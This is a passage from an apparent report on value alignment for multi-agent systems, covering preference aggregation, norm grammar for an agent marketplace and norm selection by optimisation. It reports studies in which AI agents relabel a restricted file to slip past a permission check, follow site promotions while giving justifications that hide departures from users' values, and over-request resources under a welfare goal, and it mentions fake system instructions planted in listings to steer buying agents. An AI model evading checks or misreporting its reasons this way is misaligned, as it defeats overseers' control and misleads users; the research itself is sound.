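measures how much α prefers state *s′* to state *s* as far as *v* is concerned. A positive number means that *s′* is better, a negative number means that it is worse, and zero means that α is indifferent. The number may depend only on properties relevant to the value. Someone who values equality between men and women would prefer a state with equal pay, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 should make no difference. Sierra and colleagues leave open how to turn such properties into a number.

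A value criterion, which scores one state at a time, provides a simple way to measure preferences between states. If *c(s)* is the score of state *s*, the preference for moving from *s* to *s′* can be half the difference, ½[c(s′) − c(s)], which always lies between −1 and 1. A change that raises the privacy score from −0.6 to 0.8 then gives a preference of 0.7. Unlike the original definition, this version rules out circular preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B and A to C.

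In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate the approach and list several gaps. The approach does not account for how sure people are of their preferences, and at the time nobody had validated their version on real data.

A designer with several people and several values needs to combine these numbers. Sierra and colleagues describe four ways to aggregate them:

- Combine one person's preferences across all the values.
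- Combine everyone's preferences on one value.
- Combine the overall preferences of each person into one for the group.
- Combine the group's preferences on each value into one overall preference.

The designer can therefore reach a single figure for the group in two ways. The first is to work out each person's overall view, then combine those views across the group. The second is to work out the group's view on fairness and its view on privacy, then combine the two.

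### The order of aggregation can change the answer

Suppose a norm affects two people as follows, where positive numbers are improvements.

| | Fairness | Privacy | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second person | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

A cautious designer might judge the norm by the value it serves worst, but the result then depends on the order in which the same scores are combined. If the designer takes each person's lowest score first, it is −0.4 for everyone, so the average is −0.4 and the norm looks harmful. If the designer averages the scores for each value first, fairness and privacy both get 0.2, so the lowest score is 0.2 and the norm looks beneficial.

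Suppose a designer combines scores across people by averaging and across values by taking the lowest. Going value by value means averaging each value's scores across people, then taking the lowest average. Going person by person means finding each person's lowest score, then averaging those. Going value by value never gives a lower figure than going person by person, because one person's gain on a value can offset another's loss before the lowest average is taken. An operator who wanted to justify a norm would therefore have a reason to go value by value, so the operator should fix the order before seeing the results.

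Plain averages give 0.2 by either route, as Sierra and colleagues point out. But the two routes agree only if everyone gives the values the same weights. If each person puts 90 per cent of the weight on the value that the norm improves for them, each person's score and the group's score are 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.68. If each puts 90 per cent on the other value, the result is −0.28. Going value by value gives 0.2 in both cases, because it averages out the differences between people before applying any weights. Going person by person is safer where people care about different things, but it requires knowing each person's priorities.

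### What each method does to minorities

A norm scored by its average effect on people can rate well even if it badly harms a small minority. Scoring it by its effect on the worst-off person avoids this, but then one person's bad outcome can rule out a norm that benefits everyone else.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a family of methods that can lean either way. They look for the group score *x* that is closest to the individual scores *xᵢ*, by minimising

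[ Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where *wᵢ* is the influence of person *i*. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. The designer sets *p*, and a higher *p* gives more importance to large disagreements. For a single score and equal influence, *p* = 1 gives the median, so a majority that agrees gets its way. At *p* = 2 the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches infinity, the result moves to the midpoint between the two most extreme people, regardless of how many others there are.

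The table applies these methods to two invented groups of ten.

| Method | Nine people at 0.6, one at −0.8 | Nine people at −0.2, one at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp with *p* = 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Average (*p* = 2) | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| ℓp with *p* = 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ℓp with *p* = ∞ | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Worst case | −0.80 | −0.20 |

In the first group, raising *p* protects the one person whom the norm harms. In the second, the norm harms nine people slightly and benefits one a lot, and raising *p* favors the one who benefits, so the norm gets a positive score at *p* = ∞. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this end of the scale egalitarian and link it to concern for the worst-off, but a high *p* favors whoever is furthest from the consensus. That is reasonable if the numbers represent opinions about what a value means. If they represent gains and losses, a designer who wants to protect the worst-off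 should score the norm by its worst case.

The choice of *p* can change which value comes out ahead. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined survey results from 34 European countries on two values, religiosity and permissiveness, weighted by population. At *p* = 1, permissiveness led by 0.556 to 0.444, reflecting countries such as Germany and France. At *p* = 3, religiosity was slightly ahead, and at *p* = ∞ it led by 0.580 to 0.420. The result had moved towards the most extreme country, Georgia, which preferred religiosity by 0.94. Population had no effect at *p* = ∞ because the weights drop out of the calculation.

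Both ends of the scale can also produce an uninformative consensus. At *p* = ∞, all five of the Dutch residents' values tied for importance. The researchers also combined the residents' views on which energy policies promoted which values. The most popular link between a policy and a value had only 45.2 per cent support, so at *p* = 1 the consensus was that no policy promoted any value. At *p* = ∞, each link scored exactly 0.5 because at least one resident had made it and at least one had not. The average was more informative because it gave the percentage of residents who made each link.

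Mathematics cannot settle which method of combining people's welfare is right. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people would agree to add up everyone's welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls held that they would agree to judge a society by its worst-off members. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have questioned how either of them could know what rational people would agree to. A designer can still evaluate a norm under several methods. If the norm does well under all of them, the choice of method doesn't matter. If it does well under only some, the people affected should know that the result depends on the method.

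Another possibility is to form several groups instead of seeking a single consensus. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let each person state how far they are willing to move from their own position, then form groups whose members can all accept a shared one. A move counts as larger on values that the person weights heavily. In the example of the two friends who differ about the importance of safety, the same change to the car's safety rating counts as about three times as large for the one who cares more. On the Dutch and European data, people ended up substantially better off by this measure than under existing methods. This is partly to be expected, since smaller groups of like-minded people can stay closer to each member's views.

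Separate agreements work where people can follow different rules. For example, buyers on the marketplace could choose different privacy settings. But a buyer and a seller in the same trade need one rule about defects, and grouping like-minded sellers together doesn't provide it.

### Can a number stand for a value?

Tzeng and Dignum note that values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for trading one against another. Sierra and colleagues accept in a footnote that judging values by their consequences commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them. A designer can limit the problem by reporting fairness and privacy separately and setting a minimum for each, which avoids claiming that a certain amount of privacy is worth a certain amount of fairness. However, anyone deciding whether to lower the privacy minimum in exchange for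 fairer deals still has to weigh one against the other.

The meaning of a value also changes with context. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white in some Asian ones. In Osman and d'Inverno's network, the general concept can stay the same while the properties beneath it change. Opposite views within the same setting are harder to handle. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. If their judgements of gun control are −1 and +1, the average is 0, so the group would rank security first but have no view on gun control, which represents neither person. Abia and colleagues suggest combining interpretations mathematically only when they are fairly close. For deeper disagreements, discussion is a better option,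 though it is slower and may not produce agreement.

Any measurable proxy for a value can also be wrong or open to gaming. Billhardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that values are easily misspecified when made operational, and propose learning them from people's preferences, grouping similar people together. This could reduce designers' errors, but a learned measure is still a proxy. If the mutual-aid community counts occasions of help, a member could earn a day's help with moving house by watering someone's plants a few times. Counting hours instead would prevent that but encourage people to work slowly. Designers can make gaming harder by measuring outcomes instead of what agents report, and by using several measures that are difficult to satisfy at once.

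Smart and colleagues argue more broadly that treating values as preferences to maximise assumes that values belong to individuals, stay fixed and make sense apart from the society in which people hold them. It also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the definition. Osman and d'Inverno's answer is to let people see the network and approve or reject parts of it, without expecting them to set the importance of every item. This is better than leaving the designer's choices implicit, because people can challenge them, but others still can't change those choices unless the operator commits to acting on objections. The definitions will need revision after deployment anyway, as people's values change.

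### Two criteria for the marketplace

For fair dealing, the operator cannot observe what a selling agent knew, but it can have an independent inspector examine a random sample of delivered items. Let *P* be the price and *D* the amount by which undisclosed defects reduce the item's value. The score for a sale is

F = 1 − 10 × D/P

with a minimum of −1. A sale with no undisclosed defects scores 1. If hidden defects remove 10 per cent of the price the score is 0, and from 20 per cent upwards it is −1. In the earlier example, the seller concealed a worn battery that reduced the laptop's value to the buyer by €60, and sold it for €380. If the inspector also puts the loss at €60, the sale scores −0.58. Had the agent disclosed the defect and sold the laptop for €320, it would have scored 1.

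For privacy, the operator lists four protected items for each principal: home address, contact details, price limit and trading history. Each principal's score starts at 1 and drops by 0.5 for each item that reaches the other side without consent before payment. The negotiation receives the lower of the two principals' scores, so protecting the seller's information cannot make up for revealing the buyer's. If a buying agent reveals only its principal's price limit, the negotiation scores 0.5.

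The score for the whole marketplace is the average over the sampled sales or negotiations. If 95 sales out of 100 score 1 and five score −1, the average is 0.9, which looks reassuring even though five buyers were badly cheated. The operator should therefore also report the average for the worst tenth of sales, which here is 0.

Both measures have known gaps. The fairness score penalises defects the seller didn't know about. That is acceptable for judging how well the market serves buyers, but punishing a particular seller would require more evidence. The privacy score misses anything a selling agent works out from the pattern of bids. To check for this, the operator could run test trades for identical laptops, giving some buyers a limit of €350 and others a limit of €450. If sellers consistently make worse offers to the buyers with the higher limit, they are somehow learning about that limit.

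The fairness score also ignores how the buyer and seller divide the gains. A flawless laptop sold for €399 to someone who would pay at most €400 scores a perfect 1, although nearly all the benefit may go to the seller, which some buyers would call unfair. The operator left the division of gains out of the score because people come to the marketplace to bargain. That choice is one of the things it should ask buyers and sellers about before adopting the criterion.

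## Writing norms for dealings among agents and with people

The marketplace operator can use the privacy criterion to count how often a buyer's price limit leaks, but an agent needs to know what it must and must not do. The operator therefore has to write norms, and some of the agents reading them will work for principals who profit from a misreading.

### The parts of a norm

A useful checklist comes from political science. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom broke the rules that people live by into parts, and Ostrom (2005) later revised the scheme. A complete rule has five parts:

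- who is bound
- whether the act is required, forbidden or allowed
- the act or outcome itself
- the conditions under which the rule applies
- what follows a breach, which they call the "or else"

In one example, villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, and owners who break this rule pay a fine. The rule applies to every villager. Because it forbids an outcome, villagers can choose how to keep their animals out of the channels.

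Leaving a detail out of a norm usually makes it broader. A norm that names nobody binds everyone in the group, and one that gives no conditions applies at all times and in all places. Suppose the operator writes "do not reveal a buyer's spending limit". By default, this norm also binds the buyer's own agent, which might otherwise mention her limit to end a hopeless negotiation.

Crawford and Ostrom use the word "rule" only for statements with all five parts. They call a statement without an "or else" a norm, but designers of agent systems use that word more broadly. According to Ostrom, a genuine "or else" exists only if the group has decided on the consequence, another rule or norm allows or requires somebody to impose it, and somebody is responsible for watching for breaches. For a selling agent to lose a €50 deposit, the operator needs one norm that lets it keep money it would otherwise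 have to return, and another that requires somebody to check the message logs.

*IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) describes software that converts rules written in a later version of this grammar into tables and diagrams. This version separates the thing acted on from whoever receives it, and the conditions that trigger a norm from limits on how it is carried out. In Frantz's example, an officer who observes or learns of a violation must fine and report the violator. The software can split "fine and report" into two duties, so an officer who imposes the fine but files no report has fulfilled only one of them. Frantz built the tool for analysing laws and customs, so a designer would still have to connect its output to whatever checks the agents' behaviour.

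### One norm in three forms

Suppose a buying agent tells a selling agent that its principal can pay up to €400 for a laptop, and the deal falls through. If the selling agent passes that figure on, other sellers who might have asked for €340 can ask for €395. The operator wants a norm to prevent this.

The operator could write the rule in plain language, such as "Do not pass a buyer's spending limit to other sellers." Buyers can understand this too, and a language model will probably recognise "she can go to four hundred" as a breach. But the sentence leaves unclear whether a selling agent may advise another to "start high with this one", or send the figure to a pricing service that works for several shops. The operator also hasn't decided whether the ban ever ends, or whether the buyer can waive it.

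To fill in the parts of the grammar, the operator has to make those decisions.

| Part | The spending-limit norm |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every selling agent, and anyone it shares the limit with |
| Required, forbidden or allowed | Forbidden |
| Act | Stating, hinting at or confirming |
| Object | The highest price a buyer has said she would pay, or anything worked out from it |
| Recipient | Anyone acting for a different seller |
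| Conditions | From when the agent learns the limit until 90 days after the negotiation ends, unless the buyer has agreed to that recipient |
| Or else | The operator keeps the agent's €50 deposit |

A shortened version in Frantz's notation looks like this:

`Cac{If A(selling agent) I(learns) Bdir(buyer's spending limit)}, A(selling agent) D(must not) I(pass) Bdir(limit) to Bind(other seller) Cex(without the buyer's consent), or else O{A(operator) I(keeps) Bdir(deposit)}`

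The labels mark who is bound (A), whether the act is forbidden (D), the act (I), what the agent passes on (Bdir) and to whom (Bind). Cac is the trigger, Cex limits how the agent may act, and O is the penalty. A program can now check the sender, the recipient, the date and whether the buyer's consent is on file, though recognising a hint still takes a language model or a person. But a precise norm also shows agents exactly where it stops applying. An agent could sell the figure on day 91, and its owner could defend the sale by citing the norm's wording.

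The operator could instead build the norm into the message system. It could give selling agents no way to write to one another, and restrict messages between buyers and sellers to offers with an item, a price and a delivery date. Selling agents then can't pass on the limit through the marketplace, so nobody has to watch for it. The restriction is no longer a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, since a norm can only influence behaviour if the act is both possible and avoidable.

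But a buyer on this system could not ask whether the screen is scratched. The restriction also applies only within the marketplace, so two selling agents run by the same firm can share a database that the operator never sees. They could even signal through public listings, for example by using €349.40 to mean a limit of €400.

### How wording compares with software checks

In Ostrom's account, a norm with no formal penalty (no "or else") works only if the guilt, shame or damage to reputation from breaking it outweighs the gain. *Institutional AI* classifies prompts as norms of this kind. It argues that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of guilt or concern for reputation, so their governance should rely on formal penalties alone.

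An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. A planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha and holds a confidential file. It can give the work to a specialist inside Alpha or to a better one at another organisation, Beta, which may not see the file without approval. Sending the file to Beta earns 10 points, or 9 if the agent asks for approval first. The reward for staying inside Alpha starts at 10 and falls to 2 in the hardest cases. Four models ran through 384 episodes under each of six arrangements.

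| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation, out of 384 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Brief written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| Software that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Software that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

No agent tried to break the detailed rule, which carried no penalty. The rule specified that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and it included instructions for what to do instead. With the better of the two software checks, agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 episodes. The check blocked every attempt, and the agent then finished the job properly in 44 of those episodes.

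These results show that wording can matter a great deal, but not that a good prompt is enough. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent, and only points were at stake. When the detailed rule also included the file's original permission, agents committed seven violations, so more information did not always help. The 46 violations by agents with no rule show how attractive the forbidden route was. They don't measure how often agents disobey, because those agents had not been told of the restriction.

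The marketplace operator can use more than one form. It can give agents the plain sentence with its reasons, use the grammar to settle disputes, and build part of the norm into the channel between sellers, which the operator controls.

### When norms conflict

Suppose the marketplace also has a norm against fraud. A selling agent that suspects a buyer of fraud must send the negotiation record to every other seller she is dealing with. If the record contains her spending limit, the agent is both required and forbidden to send it.

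Lawyers have maxims for such cases: a norm from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a specific norm overrides a general one, and a later norm overrides an earlier one. Here the operator wrote both norms, so the first maxim doesn't settle the conflict. The second doesn't either, because the fraud norm is more specific about the situation and the privacy norm is more specific about the information. The third would make the buyer's privacy depend on which norm the operator happened to write first.

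The operator could rank privacy above fraud prevention. A ranking is easy to apply and covers conflicts that nobody foresaw, but agents then ignore the lower norm entirely whenever the two conflict. An exception can preserve more of both norms, for instance by requiring the agent to remove the spending limit from the record before sending it. But a careless exception is worse than none, because if agents could share limits whenever they suspected fraud, they would have an incentive to suspect many buyers.

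Norms written in the grammar are easier to check for conflicts, because a program can look for an act that one norm requires and another forbids under overlapping conditions. Twenty norms make 190 pairs, which is manageable. Some conflicts appear only among three or more norms. Suppose a selling agent must answer every offer within a minute, must get its owner's approval before answering, and must not contact the owner at night. It can satisfy any two of these norms if the owner replies promptly, but not all three when an offer arrives at 2 a.m. Twenty norms make 1,140 groups of three, so it is useful to run simulated trades as well as check the text.

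A permission can also imply a prohibition. Ostrom points out that a rule allowing people to cut trees with a permit implies that they may not cut them without one. Similarly, a marketplace norm that lets agents share delivery details after payment suggests that they may not share them before. The operator should state whether agents may do anything that no norm forbids, or only what some norm allows.

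### What happens to a duty when an agent delegates

A norm that binds "selling agents" may not reach the translation service or pricing tool that a selling agent uses. Similarly, unwritten constraints got lost in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied.

Prohibitions, duties and permissions need different treatment when agents delegate. A prohibition on sharing information should bind whoever holds the information. A duty to act should stay with the agent that delegated it until somebody has done the work. Otherwise the selling agent and its helper can each assume that the other has disclosed the worn battery. Permissions must not grow as agents pass them on. If a buying agent may spend €400 and tells two helpers that they can each spend €400, it has put €800 of its principal's money at risk.

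Abdullah X's experiment shows how a restriction can be lost when a file is changed. All 22 violations under the weaker software check came from scenarios in which an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could switch its visible permission to "allowed" although nobody had lifted the restriction. In one episode, an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the current permission blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. The agent wasn't instructed to look for a loophole, but it knew from its instructions which permission the software checked. DeepSeek committed 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models never used the loophole. But in a smaller set of harder cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in 25 per cent of episodes under the same check.

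The software that checked the original permission closed this gap. It still let the agent send the file once somebody had approved the transfer or an authorised process had removed the sensitive content. A marketplace operator could protect the spending limit in the same way, by attaching the restriction to the figure so that any summary or translation containing it is restricted too. It would be harder to decide whether the restriction should also cover a statement like "this buyer isn't worried about price".

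Only the planning agent in this experiment was a live model. Once it delegated the task to a specialist with the right skills, the simulation marked the work as done. The results therefore show how an agent hands over protected information, not whether the receiving agent respects the restriction.

### Norms for dealings with people

A norm requiring agents to disclose that they are AI is safer if it covers every conversation, not only those with people, because a selling agent often can't tell whether it is dealing with a person or another agent. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty for systems that interact directly with people, except where it is obvious that they are AI. The agent should make the disclosure at the start of the conversation and name its principal. If an employee takes over halfway through, the buyer should be told that as well.

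The operator might add a rule that a buyer may ask to deal with a human. Ostrom notes that a permission becomes an effective right only when somebody else has a matching duty. Unless the rules also require the seller to provide a person within, say, one working day, the seller can ignore the request.

An agent's authority also needs firmer limits than a description of what its principal cares about. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave four web agents 14 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, on replicas of sites including Amazon and Airbnb. The instructions included one of 12 values or preferences, or none. The agents generally acted on this guidance, for example by using relevant search filters. But in the six tasks whose pages carried promotions, such as discount and best-seller badges, the agents frequently followed these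 cues instead. They then took shorter routes through the site and gave justifications that hid the departure from the user's values.

An operator can ask each buyer for limits that software checks at payment, such as a maximum price per item, a maximum total and an expiry date. The operator can hide these limits from sellers, so enforcing them doesn't expose the buyer to the problem that the spending-limit norm addresses.

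Telling an agent its limit can influence what it asks for. In a second experiment by Abdullah X, four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system capped every request at 30. When the agents had to maximise everyone's welfare and could not see the cap, only 2 of the 256 requests from agents that needed less than 30 were for exactly 30. When they could see the cap, 16 were. With agents that served only their own principal, the number rose from 0 to 7. Both numbers fell to zero when the instructions also said to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed. The effect was small, but it is easy to prevent. For example, a buyer can tell her agent that €400 is the most it may pay and that she would like to pay less.

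Some acts should require the principal's approval each time. Mistakes get through if the agent asks too seldom, but people start approving without reading if it asks too often. As a rough guide, the agent should ask when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of the interruption. If an agent chooses wrongly in 2 per cent of purchases and an interruption takes about €1 worth of its principal's time, it should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than €50. The threshold should also apply to the day's total, or an agent could avoid it by splitting an order. Asking must not put the agent at much of a disadvantage. In the file experiment, the DeepSeek agent relabelled the file even though asking for approval meant losing only one point out of ten.

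Third parties are harder to protect, because they never signed up for the marketplace and may not know that a trade affects them. A laptop's previous owner can't object to the sale of her old photographs if she doesn't know they are still on the disk. A norm that protects her has to give someone in the trade a duty. For example, it could require a selling agent, before it lists the laptop, to have its principal confirm that he has wiped the disk.

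### People whose agents bargain badly

A norm can treat all agents alike and still leave some people much worse off because their agents are less capable. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language-model agents negotiate the prices of real consumer products, with one agent as the buyer and the other as the seller. Some models secured considerably better deals for their users than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

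*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied whole markets in a simulation built at Microsoft. Customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors by dealing with the agents of competing businesses. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find a suitable business, ask about anything it couldn't see, and pay.

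The researchers calculated each customer's gain as

U = V × F − P

where *V* is what the order is worth to her, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $20 on average, so it is worth $40 to her. If her agent buys it for $18 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, she gains $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses the full $18.

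Even with an imperfect keyword search, agents running on the leading models did better for customers than picking at random among businesses that sold the right items, or picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking other features. The agents had to ask about details that the search didn't give them, which supports leaving room for free conversation. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. An agent running on the smaller Qwen3-14b did badly in both conditions. In some runs it stopped without paying. In others it bought too much without comparing the options, which a limit on the price of a single item wouldn't prevent.

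In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up an agent's working memory and produce poor early offers, which agents tend to accept. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones.

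Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But a marketplace also has to work for people with old or cheap agents, and the results count against some norms that sound fair. For example, requiring the operator to show buyers every matching listing could leave them worse off. A shorter list may serve them better, but the operator would then need a norm against favouring sellers who pay it. To reduce the advantage of speed, the operator could hold all the offers that arrive within ten minutes and deliver them together in random order. A buying agent might still favour the first offer on the list, but no seller could secure that place by answering faster.

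After the bargaining, the operator could require the buyer's own approval for any price more than 20 per cent above recent sales of the same model, or give her a day to cancel. A right to cancel helps people who check what their agents have bought, but it makes every sale less certain for honest sellers. The operator could also offer buyers a competent agent for free. That would address the inequality more directly, but the operator earns money from sales, so buyers would have reason to question whether the agent was acting in their interest.

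### Cases that no list covers

Bansal and colleagues also wrote descriptions that a dishonest restaurant might use to mislead customers' agents. One listed fake awards, another invented reviews, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others contained fake system instructions telling agents to choose the restaurant, or claimed that the police were investigating its competitors. If an operator saw the fake awards and responded by banning false credentials, the ban would not cover the warning about food poisoning. A ban on all false statements would cover both, but not a true statement presented in a misleading way.

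*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why a longer list doesn't solve this. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing more terms takes time and money, and courts can't verify every relevant fact. The same is true of the objectives that designers give AI systems. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired for the job would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it, because law, custom and a sense of what the employer would want supply the missing term.

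On this view, agents need judgement about a norm's purpose as well as its text. Suppose a rival seller asks a selling agent only whether a buyer is "worth the trouble". Answering yes would neither state the most she will pay nor clearly hint at it. But if the agent understands that the norm exists to stop sellers from exploiting what she is prepared to pay, it will decline to answer.

However, agents can also misuse a purpose. In the computing experiment, Abdullah X told agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, with no cap on requests, to maximise everyone's welfare instead of their own principal's payoff. Efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. Some agents reasoned that the wider goal justified requesting more than their own task needed. The experiment tested this on only one model, and the researcher noticed the pattern only after the main analysis, so it needs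 a separate test. The misleading justifications that Gebreegziabher and colleagues found point to a similar risk. On a marketplace, the selling agent's principal also gains whenever the agent interprets the norm loosely.

One way to limit this is to let an agent rely on a norm's purpose to refuse something that the text allows, but not to do something that the text forbids. If the agent thinks the text forbids something harmless or necessary, it has to ask. This rule will make agents too cautious at times, and it doesn't suit emergencies, for which the operator should write explicit exceptions.

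Somebody also has to answer the questions that agents raise. Courts answer many such questions about human contracts, and their decisions guide people who were not involved in the case. The marketplace operator can do something similar by publishing its rulings. If it decides that "start high with this one" counts as a hint about a buyer's limit, it can add that example to the norm, where every selling agent will read it before the next negotiation.

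## Choosing norms from a list by the values they support

The marketplace operator may not be able to adopt all the candidate norms it has written. Some conflict, some duplicate one another, and enforcing each one takes resources. Even 20 candidates make more than a million possible norm sets, too many to compare by hand.

Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez et al., 2017) considered only how the norms relate to one another and what they cost. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia et al., 2018) added the values that each norm supports. The designer scores every norm on every value, from −1 if the norm works entirely against the value to +1 if it fully promotes it. The designer also ranks or weights the values, for instance from a survey of the people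 affected. A program then finds the permitted set of norms with the highest total.

### The selection problem

Two norms don't belong in the same set if they conflict, if they are substitutes, or if one already covers the other. In the 2018 paper's example of an airport border, letting everyone cross freely conflicts with making everyone register a passport. Registering a passport and filling in a form with the passport's details are substitutes, so one is enough. A norm that all passengers must fill in the form already covers visitors, so a separate norm for them is redundant.

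Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the designer adopts norm *i* and 0 if not. Let *sᵢᵥ* be the norm's support for value *v*, and *wᵥ* the weight of that value. The problem is then to

maximise Σᵢ xᵢ (Σᵥ wᵥ sᵢᵥ)

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that do not belong together.

The designer can add a budget *b* by requiring Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ b, where *cᵢ* is the cost of norm *i*. The 2018 version also rewards low cost and covering as many candidate norms as possible, with a separate weight for each aim.

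The problem is NP-hard, but standard software can solve it for long lists of norms. On a desktop computer, the hardest problems that Serramia and colleagues generated took about 7 seconds on average to solve with 1,000 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000. Including values made little difference to the solving time.

The program takes into account only the conflicts that someone has recorded. In the airport example, the researchers marked free crossing as incompatible with requiring a form from all passengers, but not with requiring one from only local residents or only visitors. The solution they report lets everyone cross without further formalities, yet requires one of those two groups to fill in the form. Their later version of the example records the missing conflicts.

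### Four norms for the marketplace

Suppose the marketplace operator has four candidate norms and weights fair dealing at 0.6 and privacy at 0.4. Publishing offers (norm A) helps traders see whether a price is reasonable. It scores slightly positive on privacy because the operator plans to remove names. The last two columns show each norm's weighted score, first with these weights and then with them swapped.

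| Norm | Fair dealing | Privacy | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish all offers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| B: keep offers confidential | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| C: disclose that you are an agent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D: delete buyer data after sale | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Norms A and B cannot both be chosen. With the original weights, the set A, C and D scores highest, at 1.20 against 1.10 for B, C and D. If the weights are swapped, B, C and D scores highest, at 1.30 against 1.10.

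The choice between A and B changes when the weight of fair dealing falls below about 0.53, so a survey that puts the weight between 0.5 and 0.7 doesn't determine which to choose. C and D belong to the best set whatever the weights, because neither conflicts with any other norm or scores below zero. The operator could therefore adopt C and D now and consult buyers and sellers further about publishing offers.

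Small changes in the support scores can also change which norms are chosen. Traders may recognise a buyer from her pattern of bids even without her name. If the operator lowers A's privacy score from 0.1 to −0.2 for this reason, A's total under the original weights drops to 0.46 and B beats it. Correcting a missed conflict between norms can have the same effect. If published offers stay online and count as buyer data, the operator can't adopt both A and D. The best set containing A is then A and C, which scores 0.88, less than the set of B, C and D.

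### Deriving support from judgements of actions

In the 2018 method, the designer chooses the support scores. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) instead derives them from two ethical judgements about the action a norm regulates. For each value, the designer judges how praiseworthy it is to do the action (*d*) and to omit it (*o*), both on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean blame. Doing and omitting an action can't both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy, so *d* and *o* must have opposite signs unless one is zero.

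The support for each kind of norm is then:

- (d − o)/2 for requiring the action
- −(d − o)/2 for forbidding it
- ε(d − o)/2 for permitting it, where the designer chooses ε between 0 and 1

An agent deserves little credit for disclosing that it is an agent, say 0.2, but a lot of blame for hiding it, say −0.8. Requiring disclosure therefore gets (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, which is norm C's score for fair dealing. A norm that sellers must pay the return postage when a buyer changes her mind gets only 0.4, because paying is generous (0.8) but refusing is not wrong (0). The formula gives more support to requiring what people owe one another than to requiring kindness, even when the kindness is more admirable.

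Serramia and colleagues work through a game in which agents find rubbish in their way. The designer ranks civility above timeliness. They turn the ranking into weights by giving the lowest value a weight of 1 and each higher value one more than the sum of the weights below it, so civility gets twice the weight of timeliness. They set ε to 1, which treats permissions like obligations.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
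|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Only one of these norms can apply, and the first is chosen. If the designer ranked timeliness first, the totals would be −0.6, −1.5 and 1, and agents would be allowed to kick rubbish out of their way.

Deriving the scores also helps the operator check them. If norm B forbids what norm A requires, B's scores must be the opposite of A's, −0.9 for fair dealing and −0.1 for privacy. A would then score higher than B under any weights. The operator can defend B's positive scores only if B regulates a different action, such as encrypting offers so that only the buyer and seller can read them.

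### A case study with survey data

Serramia and colleagues tried the method on real opinions from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, taken from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They considered whether each country should permit or prohibit adoption by gay couples, and whether it should permit or prohibit divorce. The two values were religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and permissiveness got the remaining weight.

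The researchers based the judgements on survey answers, which they converted to a scale from −1 to 1. They used religious respondents' average answer as the judgement under religion, and other respondents' average as the judgement under permissiveness.

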